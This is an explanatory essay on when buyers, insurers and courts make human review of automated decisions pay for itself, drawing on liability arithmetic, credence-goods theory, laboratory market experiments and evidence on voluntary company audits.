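# When Buyers, Insurers and Courts Reward Firms for Keeping Humans in Control

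## What it means for human oversight to pay for itself

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person checks what the software does and can correct or stop it. Banks, hospitals, airlines and law firms all use some form of it, and European law requires it for certain decisions. It is also expensive. Software can prepare a loan decision or a legal letter in seconds, and paying a person to review it before it goes out may cost more than the rest of the process. A firm that drops the review can cut its price, and its competitors must then match that price or persuade customers to pay more. People usually expect competition to eliminate human review wherever the law allows it.

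That expectation leaves out what a firm can gain from oversight. Buyers may pay more for work that a person has checked, and insurers may charge less to cover it. Courts may order smaller payments from a firm that checks its work, if only because it injures fewer people. When do these rewards exceed the cost of the reviewer?

### Real and nominal oversight

Oversight is real when the human reviewer has the authority, information and time to check, change or stop what the system does. It is nominal when the reviewer is formally in charge but in practice approves whatever the system proposes. A customer usually cannot tell which kind a firm has, because the letter they receive is the same and is signed with the same name in both cases.

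The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from Britain's data protection regulator, treats human involvement as meaningful only if the reviewer understands the system's logic and limits, considers the relevant data, and can alter the result before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. The standard is not especially high. In one of the regulator's examples, clocking-in software flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager meets the standard by reviewing the data before deciding to issue a warning.

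A compulsory signature may not count as human oversight. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles a person can have in a process. A "gate" must give approval before the process can finish, while a "switch" can redirect a process that would otherwise run by itself. A mandatory sign-off makes the person a gate, but Baum and Laux argue that oversight in the legal sense requires a switch who is prepared and able to intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) states that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight.

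*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how easily people fall into routine when they supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. The agents produce more material than anyone can read and repeatedly ask for approval, until the supervisor stops looking closely. Long use of automation also weakens the skills a reviewer needs to spot mistakes.

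Firms' own accounts of their oversight do little to show whether it pays for itself. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research on British organisations that have adopted AI, in which 84% reported checking its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. A firm whose reviewer clicks through everything could honestly count itself among the 84%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a more demanding measure and the one that can be given a monetary value.

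### The break-even test

Two quantities matter besides the reviewer's wage. The oversight premium is the extra price that buyers actually pay for a service because a human oversees it. Expected liability is the chance of a harmful error, times the chance that the error leads to a payment, times the size of the payment. Oversight pays for itself when

**oversight premium + fall in expected liability ≥ cost of the human**

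Take an invented firm whose software prepares small legal claims. Review by a person costs $5 a case. Without review, 0.4% of cases contain a harmful error, and with it 0.1% do. The average harmful error costs the customer $4,000, and one harm in four leads to a payment, which covers the whole loss. Expected liability per case is then:

- without review, 0.004 × ¼ × $4,000 = $4
- with review, 0.001 × ¼ × $4,000 = $1

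Review saves the firm $3 and costs it $5, so review breaks even only if buyers pay at least $2 more for a reviewed case than for an unreviewed one.

Review cuts the average harm per case, whoever bears it, from $16 to $4. It prevents $12 of harm for $5, but the firm still loses $2 per case unless customers make up the difference, because only one in four harms leads to a payment. If a little over 40% did, review would pay for itself with no premium.

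Few harms end in a payment, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) lists several reasons for this in AI legal advice. Providers disclaim liability in their terms of service and label the product "legal information" or "self-help". Customers have to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. Those who used the software because they could not afford a lawyer would also need a lawyer to sue its maker.

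Customers bear the losses that the firm does not pay for, which are $12 a case without review and $3 with it. A customer who knew these figures should be willing to pay up to $9 for the review, far more than the $2 needed. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds the same logic in economic models of product safety, where customers' willingness to pay can partly or wholly replace liability as a reason for firms to take care. This incentive is weaker when customers cannot see how safe the product is, although a firm's reputation can make up for some of what they cannot see. If the harm falls on someone who buys nothing from the firm, the firm cannot recover the $9 through its prices.

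### Why insurance is mostly the same money

An insured firm pays premiums in advance, and its insurer pays most of the damages. Trout describes risk-based premiums as bringing expected losses forward and spreading them over time. So most of the $3 that the firm saves through review will come as lower premiums. The fall in damages and the fall in premiums are the same $3, so counting both would give $6 and lead to the wrong conclusion that a $5 reviewer needs no help from customers.

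The two amounts need not match exactly, because insurers add their own costs and profit to the price, and the firm usually still pays the first part of each claim. More importantly, if the insurer cannot see what the reviewer does, or charges every firm the same, a fully insured firm saves nothing by checking, and buyers have to cover the whole $5.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, is hopeful about insurers as private regulators but also notes that some have underpriced risk to win market share and some have encouraged box-ticking. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) makes the related point that insurers and their clients sometimes find lawyers a more attractive way to limit liability than safety engineers. The formula shows why this is tempting. Suppose a reviewer catches nothing, but courts order payment for one harm in sixteen instead of one in four because there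 is a signature on file. Expected liability falls from $4 to $1, as it does under real review, but customers suffer as many errors as before.

### How the required premium moves

The $2 is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes the example in one respect and keeps the $5 reviewer.

| Case | Expected liability without review | Expected liability with review | Extra price buyers must pay |
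|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $4 | $1 | $2 |
| Unreviewed rival pays only a quarter of its damages | $1 (the rival's) | $1 | $5 |
| Review is nominal, and errors fall only to 0.3% | $4 | $3 | $4 |
| Software alone errs in 0.1% of cases, and human intervention raises this to 0.15% | $1 | $1.50 | $5.50 |

A judgment-proof firm has too few assets or too little insurance to pay the damages it causes. Amir and colleagues regard AI legal services as a classic case, because a young company with little money can serve thousands of users, and one systematic error could cost those users far more than the company owns. In the example, a judgment-proof rival bears $1 a case, while the solvent firm that reviews bears $6. Without the review, the solvent firm would still face $4 of expected liability a case, against the rival's $1.

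Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy. If premiums follow risk, the rival's cost rises back to about $4 and the gap falls back to about $2. Trout notes that the insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has no interest in covering damages it would never have to pay. Amir and colleagues would go further and rely on insurance instead of mandatory human review, which they think would price out the people the software could help most. In their example, a passenger with a $50 claim against an airline will not pay a lawyer $500 but might pay $10 for software, and a $5 review would raise that price by half. Their objection is strong for small claims, but insurance only compensates the passenger after a mistake, and a good reviewer would prevent some mistakes.

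Nominal review looks bad for the firm only because the firm is paying full price for the reviewer. A reviewer who merely clicks "approve" might cost 50 cents but still saves $1 of liability, so he pays for himself even if customers pay nothing extra. If customers cannot tell nominal review from real review and pay the same premium for both, the firm earns $2.50 a case more from nominal review. This is probably the most worrying number in the example, because the market then rewards firms for replacing real review with nominal review.

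Better software also reduces how much a reviewer can save. Once the software alone errs in only 0.1% of cases, the firm's expected liability is $1 a case, and even a perfect reviewer could save no more than that. An imperfect reviewer may make results worse; Gaube and colleagues point to studies in which overseers introduced errors and biases of their own. A reviewer can save more when losses are large. If the average harm were $400,000 instead of $4,000, expected liability would be $100 a case at the same error rate, and a reviewer who prevented one error in ten would save $10 a case.

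### What people say and what they pay

Surveys suggest that people strongly want a human involved. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked representative samples of Swiss adults the same questions before and after the launch of ChatGPT (1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in summer 2023). Respondents chose the best way to make seven kinds of decision, including detecting fake news, granting loans, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners. Averaged over the seven, the share who wanted a human to decide without any AI rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. For the most serious decisions, it reached about 40%.

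Answers like these are stated preferences, meaning what people say they want or would pay for. An oversight premium is by definition a revealed preference, meaning one shown by what people buy. The Swiss survey mentioned no prices, so respondents could ask for a human at no cost. Often they would not be the buyers anyway, since employers pay for sorting job applications and the state pays for decisions about prisoners. Baumann and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have given the answer that sounded respectable, and that the study included no behavioural experiments to check this.

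The survey is also hard to read as demand for oversight. The share who chose an AI decision that a human always checks fell from 30.0% to 26.1%. The group that grew wanted no software at all, and a firm that adds a reviewer to its software is still selling them software.

Other surveys have the same limitation. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 88% of Australian respondents agreed that they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed AI-written summaries before sharing them. This result doesn't show how much they would pay for that review.

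When people are asked to put a price on human involvement, its value to them can even be negative. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical subscription plans that differed in monthly price and in privacy. Users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, nearly four times what they would pay to keep those conversations out of AI training. For highly sensitive tasks, the figure rose to $15.24. These are stated preferences, and the reviewers were not there to protect users from mistakes. But anyone who checks a medical or legal answer also has to read the question, and some customers may count that as a reason to pay less. When Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, sold computer games for real money, telling buyers that a human had designed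 a game did not raise what they would pay for it.

### When the law removes the cheaper version

A premium can be observed only where buyers can choose between the reviewed and the unreviewed service and know which is which. Often the law prevents this by setting a regulatory floor, a legal minimum of human involvement that no competitor may undercut. Amir and colleagues give an example from their own field. Several jurisdictions ban the unauthorised practice of law, which can in effect stop a company from giving legal advice without a licensed lawyer's oversight.

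The EU's AI Act sets minimum oversight requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's official text of *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist over-relying on them, override them and stop them. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The rule applies from 2 December 2027 to one group of high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to another, according to the annotated text of *Article 14*. Suppliers will then be unable to offer identification with only one checker, outside the exceptions, so prices will not show how much the second checker is worth to buyers.

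If a minimum level of review were compulsory in the hypothetical market, every solvent firm would bear $6 a case for review and remaining liability, and would charge accordingly. A customer who buys shows that the whole service is worth its price to her. She may value the review at $9 or at nothing, and the firm's accounts look the same either way. So a profession can earn good money from compulsory checking even if no customer chose to pay for it.

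The floor protects careful firms from the judgment-proof rival if the review is real. If the rival must also spend $5 on a proper reviewer, its cost advantage shrinks from $5 to 75 cents, but if a 50-cent click satisfies the law, the advantage is still $4.75.

An oversight premium can appear when lawmakers lower the legal minimum for human oversight, as Britain recently did. The ICO explains that the law used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects except under specific conditions, and now allows them more widely if the firm provides safeguards. Firms there now have more room to sell a version without human review. If informed customers still pay extra for the reviewed version, that extra will be an oversight premium in the strict sense.

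## Paying for quality that buyers cannot see: theory and laboratory markets

Customers will pay an oversight premium only if they believe the review happens, and they rarely see it. A firm that has collected the higher price can send the letter out unread and keep the $5 it would have spent on the reviewer. Customers who expect this will refuse to pay extra, so even an honest firm cannot recover the cost of its reviewer.

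### Experience goods and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Clothes are search goods, because a shopper can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. The buyer of a credence good cannot judge its quality even after using it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give medical treatment, repairs and a taxi ride in an unknown city as examples.

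Economists use the term "credence good" in two slightly different ways. In the first, the buyer doesn't know what she needs, like a car owner who can tell whether the car runs again but not whether it needed the expensive repair. In the second, the buyer knows what she wants but can't tell whether she got it, as with organic food. Human review can be a credence good in both senses, since the customer doesn't know whether her case contains an error that a person would catch, and she can't see whether anyone reviewed it.

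In the invented claims firm, harmful errors occur in one of every 250 unreviewed cases and one of every 1,000 reviewed cases. A person who files one claim every few years will never notice the difference from her own experience. A company that sends the firm thousands of claims could compare error rates. For that client, review is closer to an experience good whose quality becomes apparent after a delay.

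### Why an honest firm must earn more than its costs

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced its promises. They assumed that managers care only about money and that customers share information instantly and at no cost, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses all of them in the next period.

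Klein and Leffler showed that even under those conditions, where reputation ought to work well, every firm would still cheat at the ordinary competitive price. That price only just covers the cost of good work, so an honest firm earns no more than it could elsewhere and loses nothing if its customers leave. Buyers have to pay more than that, so that the firm has something to lose. Klein and Leffler call the extra "protection money" and trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths, physicians and lawyers earned more partly because people had to trust them.

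Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, made a similar argument and worked out how prices must rise with quality. The size of the margin is easy to derive. Suppose a firm handles one case per period and secretly stops reviewing. It saves an amount s on each case until customers notice, n periods later. From then on it loses its margin m, the price minus the cost of a reviewed case, in every future period. At an interest rate of r per period, the present values are:

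- gain from skipping review: s × (1 + r)/r × (1 − 1/(1 + r)^n)
- loss of future margins: m × (1 + r)/r × 1/(1 + r)^n

Honesty pays if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Cancelling the common factor and multiplying both sides by (1 + r)^n gives m ≥ ((1 + r)^n − 1) × s. In terms of the price:

**price ≥ cost with oversight + ((1 + r)^n − 1) × cost saved by skipping it**

Suppose a firm can save $5 a period by secretly lowering quality, and the interest rate is 10% a period. If customers notice after one period, the firm needs a margin of at least $0.50 a period to have no reason to cheat. With that margin, cheating would gain it $5 now but lose it $0.50 in every later period, a loss also worth $5 today. The margin it needs rises to about $3.05 if customers take five periods to notice, and to about $7.97 if they take ten.

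*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), the working paper behind the article, also covers the case where customers may not notice at all. If buyers have a one-in-ten chance of discovering the true quality in any period, the 50 cents becomes $5. If the chance is one in a hundred, it becomes $50.

Few customers would pay that. Without courts, the invented firm's customers would bear all the harm from its errors, and review would save them an average of $12 a case. The reviewer costs $5, which leaves at most $7 for the margin. If cheating takes ten periods to discover, no price is both high enough to keep the firm honest and low enough to be worth paying. Klein and Leffler accept that some high-quality goods will go unsold for this reason. The extreme case is a true credence good, whose quality buyers never discover.

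Liability reduces the margin needed to deter cheating. Under the earlier assumptions about damages, a firm that skips review saves $5 in wages but adds $3 to its expected liability, so it gains only $2. With a five-period delay, the margin needed falls from $3.05 to $1.22. An enforced regulatory minimum has a similar effect, because a firm that must do some checking saves less by cheating. But Shapiro notes that a minimum standard also removes cheap products that some buyers would have preferred.

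### How the margin could survive competition

A margin above cost attracts rivals. If they undercut one another until the price equals the cost of a reviewed case, firms have no margin left to lose by skipping the review, and so no longer have that reason to be honest.

Klein and Leffler thought that well-informed buyers would prevent this. A buyer who knows what good work costs also knows that a firm charging less than the safe price will cheat, and so does not buy from it. Allen (1984) described a similar market, in which no firm cuts its price because buyers would infer low quality and stay away.

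Firms cannot compete on price, so they spend the margin on assets that become worthless if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. These assets work like collateral, because a firm that cheats loses them. The spending also uses up the excess profit, so new firms have no reason to enter. In Shapiro's version, a newcomer sells good work at the price of bad work until it has a reputation, and the margin it earns later makes up for the early loss.

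This solution requires buyers to know roughly what review costs and to treat a low price as a warning. Klein and Leffler concede that buyers are usually unsure about costs, and that a high price may only mean the firm is inefficient. Where something else keeps rivals out, as in auditing large companies, the margin can survive without such careful buyers. Elsewhere, the margin depends on what people do when the cheapest firm doesn't have the best record.

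### What buyers did when prices competed

Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2016), in *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*, created small markets to find out. *Pricing and Trust* (Huck, Ruchala and Tyran, 2007), an earlier version, describes the design and results in detail. The researchers put 288 people, mostly students, in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 30 rounds.

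In each round, a buyer could choose a safe item, which gave the buyer 20 points and the seller 15, or a riskier purchase at a price between 40 and 85. The seller then chose the quality of the riskier purchase. High quality cost the seller 25 points more than low quality and was worth 25 points more to the buyer. Everyone could see each seller's full record of past choices, so sellers could not hide that they had cheated.

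The experimenters varied whether buyers chose among the four sellers or were randomly assigned one, and whether sellers set their own prices or had to charge 55.

| Market | Average posted price | Buyers who trusted the seller | Purchases that were high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned seller, free prices | 59.60 | 36% | 60% |
| Assigned seller, fixed price | 55 | 51% | 73% |
| Choice of seller, free prices | 47.06 | 85% | 80% |
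| Choice of seller, fixed price | 55 | 90% | 94% |

Letting buyers choose their seller helped a great deal, because sellers who could lose customers behaved better and buyers trusted them more. Price competition undid part of this improvement. One purchase in five was low quality when prices could vary, compared with about one in seventeen when they were fixed.

Buyers who could choose their seller bought from the cheapest one 85% of the time and from the one with the best record only 58% of the time, though often the same seller was both. Sellers who delivered high quality earned no premium in these markets. They charged 42.42 on average, slightly less than the 44.35 charged by sellers who delivered low quality. When buyers were assigned a seller, the order reversed, with average prices of 55.35 for high quality and 52.55 for low.

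Klein and Leffler's reasoning explains much of this. At a price of 45, a seller made 15 points on a high-quality sale, the same as he made from a visitor who took the safe item, so he had little to gain from being trusted. By cheating he could make 40. Quality still stayed as high as 80%, which is perhaps surprising. But sellers earned nothing without visitors, and they protected their records until almost the end. In the last round, with no future customers to lose, many cheated.

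Judged by points, buyers were not foolish to chase low prices. They earned 1,058 on average with free prices and 831 with fixed ones, while sellers earned 504 and 758. At a price of 43, low quality hardly mattered because it left a buyer only 3 points worse off than the safe item. At 55 the loss was 15 points, and buyers had to look more closely at records. A working paper of the same title, *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods* (2013), reports that attention and quality also fall when the fixed price is too low.

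The size of the possible loss matters for human oversight. A person who saves a few dollars on a legal letter may lose a $4,000 claim. She therefore has more reason than these buyers to care about a firm's record, but is much less likely to be able to see an accurate one.

### What liability and reputation did in a credence-goods market

Dulleck and colleagues studied a harder case, in which cheating could stay hidden. In their experiment, 936 students traded for 16 rounds, again in groups of four buyers and four sellers. Every buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or major, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and cured only the minor problem, while an expensive one cost 6 and cured either problem. A cure was worth 10 to the buyer, and anyone who stayed out of the market in a round received 1.6.

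A seller could undertreat a major problem, leaving the buyer uncured, or overcharge by giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. A buyer with a minor problem was cured either way and couldn't tell which treatment he had received. Similarly, a firm that skips a promised human review has only overcharged if the software's draft is sound, but has undertreated if the draft contains an error.

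The experimenters tested four remedies in every combination. Liability prevented sellers from undertreating, and verifiability prevented them from charging for a treatment they had not given. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, although they saw only their own past dealings. Competition let buyers compare all four sellers' prices and choose.

| Remedy | Buyers who traded | Major problems undertreated | Possible gains achieved |
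|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 84% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | impossible | 92% |

Liability was by far the most effective remedy. Reputation brought in more buyers, but sellers treated them no better, and Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may have made buyers too trusting. Competition without liability lowered prices and increased trade, but did not increase the gains from trade. When buyers could both choose and recognise sellers, 64% of purchases still went to a seller with the lowest price for the expensive treatment.

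Giving buyers proof of which treatment they had received made almost no difference, though standard theory predicted that it would work as well as liability. This was partly because sellers most often charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which earned them a profit of 4 on the first and only 2 on the second. Buyers knew which treatment they had received but not which one they needed. For similar reasons, an accurate log of which cases a person reviewed may not help a customer who can't tell whether her case needed review.

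When each buyer faced a single seller, buyers paid an average of 7.77 with liability and 7.08 without it, a difference of roughly 10%. When sellers competed, the prices were almost the same, at 5.42 and 5.35. Sellers who faced both liability and competition earned an average of 1.23 a round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out. Liability improved the service and brought in nearly every buyer. But competition passed the benefit on to buyers, which is discouraging for a firm that hopes to earn money from careful work.

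The experiment also tested a perfect form of liability, because its rules made undertreatment impossible. Real firms pay for only some of the harm they cause, so they have less reason to take care than these sellers had. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose when a court cannot measure the result, as with a patient's pain.

### Later tests

Buyers in the Dulleck experiment could not see how sellers had treated other people, which might explain why reputation had so little effect. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, tested this with 320 participants and the same costs and values. Some buyers saw only their own history with each seller, while others saw everyone's. Some sellers could set their own prices, while others had fixed prices.

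Sellers undertreated and overcharged significantly more under price competition than under fixed prices. Sellers who had undertreated buyers offered lower prices in later rounds, and buyers returned to them more readily than they did under fixed prices. Public records made no significant difference to undertreatment, and under price competition, overcharging was higher when buyers could see everyone's history. Mimra and colleagues found that the gap in fraud and efficiency between price competition and fixed prices was about twice the one Huck's group had found for experience goods.

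Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 laboratory studies, including the Dulleck experiment, for *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*. Eleven produced a significant effect in the original direction, and across all 18 the effects averaged 66% of their original size. That is a reason to put more weight on a large difference, such as the one between liability and reputation, than on an exact percentage.

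Mimra and colleagues describe a field test in which the economist Henry Schneider (2012) took a car with known defects to a series of garages. At some he gave a nearby address and said he wanted a regular mechanic, and at others he said he was about to move away. The mechanics often missed necessary repairs and did unnecessary ones, and Schneider found no evidence that the prospect of repeat business made them more honest.

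### How far the results carry over

The students in the Dulleck experiment earned about €14 each. They sold an abstract good to strangers and had no professional pride or licence at stake. Klein and Leffler's model assumes that managers place no value on honesty, yet 27% of the sellers gave every buyer the right treatment in all 16 rounds when no remedy was in place. Professionals may well behave better than the students did, but they may also be more practised at cheating, since undertreatment became more common as the students gained experience.

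Dulleck and colleagues point out that medicine differs from their laboratory market, where undertreatment was the main problem. Doctors seem more prone to overtreat. Someone other than the doctor usually sets medical prices, and an insurer usually pays them. Diagnosis is also uncertain, so a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to overtreat. A firm that is liable for its software's mistakes could likewise review more cases than it needs to, and customers or their insurers would pay for the excess.

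The experiments also left out the main way Klein and Leffler expected the margin to survive, because sellers could not build a brand or buy anything they would lose by cheating. Buyers had no independent inspector to consult, and no newcomers could enter the market. The results are therefore most relevant to new online services with little brand value and easily compared prices, and less relevant to old firms with famous names.

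## Company audits: a human signature backed by liability

In an audit, an independent accountant examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they follow accepted accounting rules. The company's managers prepare these statements and often have reasons to make the business look healthier than it is. Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit most of the world's large listed companies.

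An audit is mainly a check on people, although software now does a growing share of the work. Audits are still useful evidence of the value of checking, because companies have bought them for more than a century and many small companies have been free not to.

The company pays for the audit, but lenders and investors rely on it. The company gains only if they respond to it, for instance by charging less interest or paying more for its shares. It may prefer a lenient auditor, since a critical report could lead a lender to turn it down.

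Outsiders can't easily judge the quality of an audit, which makes it a credence good. A thorough audit and a careless one usually end in the same short, favourable report, and the difference shows only if the company fails or someone uncovers a fraud. An investor who trusts an audit is therefore mostly trusting whoever signed it.

### Better information or someone to sue

A good auditor makes a company's accounts more reliable, and one with enough money can also compensate investors if the accounts turn out to be false. According to the "insurance hypothesis", investors value an audit partly for this chance of compensation. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) explains that the value of possible compensation is hard to separate from the value of better information in the United States, because the largest audit firms there have both the strongest reputations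 and the most to lose in court.

Measuring what human checking earns requires separating it from what auditors are paid for carrying liability. Suppose a company's investors have a 1 in 200 chance each year of losing $10 million through false accounts, and would recover a fifth of the loss from a solvent auditor. The right to sue is worth $10,000 a year to them (0.005 × 0.2 × $10 million), and it costs the auditor the same amount plus legal fees. An auditor who charges $10,000 more for this risk only covers the expected payouts, and any guarantor with enough money could sell the same protection without reading the accounts.

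An early test came from the collapse of Laventhol & Horwath, the seventh-largest accounting firm in the United States, which filed for bankruptcy in November 1990. Menon and Williams (1994), in *The Insurance Hypothesis and Market Prices*, examined how its clients' share prices responded to the news. The bankruptcy had not changed the clients' own businesses, but their investors could no longer expect to recover much by suing the auditor. The shares fell relative to the market, and they fell further at companies that had recently gone public. This fits the insurance hypothesis, because American law makes it easier for buyers in a public offering to sue the auditor.

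Other explanations fit too. The clients had to find a new auditor who didn't know their books, shortly before many of them closed their accounts for the year. Many lawsuits over its work had pushed Laventhol & Horwath into bankruptcy, so investors may have decided the accounts it had approved were unreliable. Newly listed companies would suffer most from that suspicion as well, since the public knows least about them.

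KPMG's tax shelter case allowed a cleaner test because it concerned tax advice, and so gave investors little new information about the quality of the firm's audits. The US Department of Justice began investigating KPMG in 2002, and until early 2005 news reports suggested that criminal charges might destroy the firm. In August 2005 KPMG reached an agreement that suspended the prosecution. *The Insurance Hypothesis* (2013) reports that shares in KPMG's audit clients fell when charges looked more likely and rose on news of a settlement. The effect seems to have been driven by clients in financial distress or at greater risk of lawsuits, whose investors were most likely to need someone to sue. The cost of changing auditors might still explain part of the effect.

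A scandal can damage an auditor even in a country where investors can hardly sue, which suggests that investors care about more than compensation. Germany has long protected auditors from shareholders' claims. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) examines KPMG's German clients after an accounting scandal at ComROAD, a company KPMG audited. The clients' shares lost 3% relative to the market around the main events. More clients than usual dropped KPMG that year, mostly small and recently listed companies similar to ComROAD.

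Skinner and Srinivasan found a stronger reaction in Japan, where lawsuits against auditors were almost unknown. ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate, had approved the accounts of Kanebo, a cosmetics company that overstated its income by about ¥200 billion ($1.9 billion) over five financial years. Three of the firm's auditors pleaded guilty to taking part, and in May 2006 the regulator suspended the firm for two months. About a quarter of its clients left, although most observers still expected it to survive. Larger companies and those with more room to grow were more likely to leave. None of the clients that left just after the suspension kept the same audit partner at the new firm, so they were not following a familiar accountant.

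So reputation matters even where courts do not. But three-quarters of ChuoAoyama's clients stayed after the guilty pleas, and the older firm that supplied most of its partners had already been involved in three accounting scandals. The fraud at Kanebo also went undiscovered for about five years, and reputation restrains auditors less when discovery is that slow.

### What companies buy when audits are optional

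Listed companies in the United States must have an audit, so we can learn little from their fees about what they would choose to buy. Private companies there can usually decide for themselves. In *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, Minnis (2010) studied the accounts of 12,802 private companies, obtained from Sageworks, a company that collects them from accounting firms and banks. Only 23% of the 26,005 yearly records came with an audit. The rest came with a cheaper service, either a review, in which an accountant gives limited assurance about the figures, or a compilation, in which the accountant puts the figures in order and gives no assurance.

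Minnis estimated that an audit lowered a company's interest rate by 0.64 percentage points, after allowing for differences in size, profits and debts. The average company owed $3.6 million, so it would save about $23,000 a year. An audit of such a company cost roughly $15,000 to $25,000, which the savings could cover in full.

When Minnis compares only companies of similar size in the same industry and year, the difference shrinks to 0.42 percentage points, or about $15,000 on the same debt. But a company that wants some assurance would otherwise buy a review, which costs 30% to 60% as much as an audit. If the audit costs $20,000, it costs $8,000 to $14,000 more than a review, so even the lower estimate of the saving covers the difference. A company that owes only $1 million would save $6,400 at the higher estimate and $4,200 at the lower one, neither of which covers that extra cost. This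 may be the simplest reason why three-quarters of the companies didn't get an audit.

The lower rates seem to come at least partly from better information. Lenders gave more weight to audited figures when setting rates. For example, a given improvement in a company's ability to cover its interest payments lowered its rate by 0.16 points more if an auditor had checked the accounts. Lenders had good reason to rely more on audited figures, because they were better predictors of future cash flow. When Minnis used each company's results to predict its cash flow a year later, they explained 29% of the variation among audited companies and 20% among the rest. Most of the advantage came from accruals, which are estimates of income earned and costs incurred before any cash changes hands. Accruals leave managers the most room for error and manipulation, so an outside accountant has the most to correct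 there.

Cassar (2011), in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, doubted that audits had caused the lower rates. By then Minnis's estimate was 0.69 points. Minnis's data did not include the owner's credit history or the terms of each loan, such as its length, its collateral or whether the rate was fixed. He also had to infer the interest rate by dividing a company's interest payments by its debts. If auditors find debts the company left out, this calculation produces a lower rate even though the bank charges the same.

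To correct for companies' freedom to choose whether to be audited, Minnis used state differences in how common audits are. He attributed these differences to state regulation of accountants. Cassar reports that fellow researchers found this hard to believe because the share of companies with audits ranged from 8.1% to 38.5%. The correction fails if a state's economy or banking market also affects how many companies buy audits.

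Cassar then tried a Federal Reserve survey of small businesses, which does record loan terms. Audits had no significant connection with interest rates once he controlled for company size. Only 411 companies in his sample had recently obtained a loan, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. He also cites Kim, Simunic, Stein and Yi, who followed private companies in South Korea over several years and found that a company's interest rate fell when it began to have audits. That is better evidence than comparing different companies at one moment, though a company may start buying audits just as its business is improving, which could also lower its rate.

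A more recent paper, *Cost of debt for private firms revisited* (Ichev, Koren and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite in data from 2006 to 2022 on 7,420 small private companies with no legal duty to have an audit. Companies that chose an audit paid higher interest rates than those that didn't, whether or not they used one of the four largest audit firms. The difference was about 1.7 percentage points, and larger in some versions of the analysis. Audited companies' earnings also predicted future performance less well, again contrary to what Minnis found.

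Ichev and colleagues attribute this to which companies buy audits. Risky companies that struggle to borrow use an audit to get a loan at all, and the bank still charges them for the risk. The audit can be worth buying anyway, because a company that would otherwise get no loan may be glad to pay both the auditor and the higher rate. Comparing interest rates can therefore badly overstate or understate what an audit is worth.

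Britain used to require audits of many private companies, then let the smaller ones opt out. This change helped researchers separate the effect of choosing an audit from the effect of the audit itself. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, found that the credit ratings of companies that kept their audits rose, even though accountants were checking them as before. Ratings fell for companies that dropped their audits.

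The ratings rose because choosing to be audited had become a sign of quality. When every company had to have an audit, having one set no company apart. Once audits became optional, a sound business could show confidence by choosing one. A legal requirement can therefore hide some of the demand for checking and also remove some of it, because customers learn less from a check that everyone must have.

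### Whether the largest firms earn more for the same work

An auditor with a better reputation should be able to charge more. In *The Market for Liars*, McLennan and Park (2003) reviewed research on whether the largest firms do. Ten of the studies they list found a premium and two found none. Some found a premium only among small clients, while a study of American city governments found one only among large clients.

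A higher fee may only reflect a harder job, so researchers have to estimate what each audit would cost. They also have to account for which clients choose which firms. If companies with simple, tidy accounts tend to choose the largest firms, those firms' fees will look modest even when their margins are high. Two studies in the review tried to correct for this, and one found that the premium grew while the other found that it disappeared.

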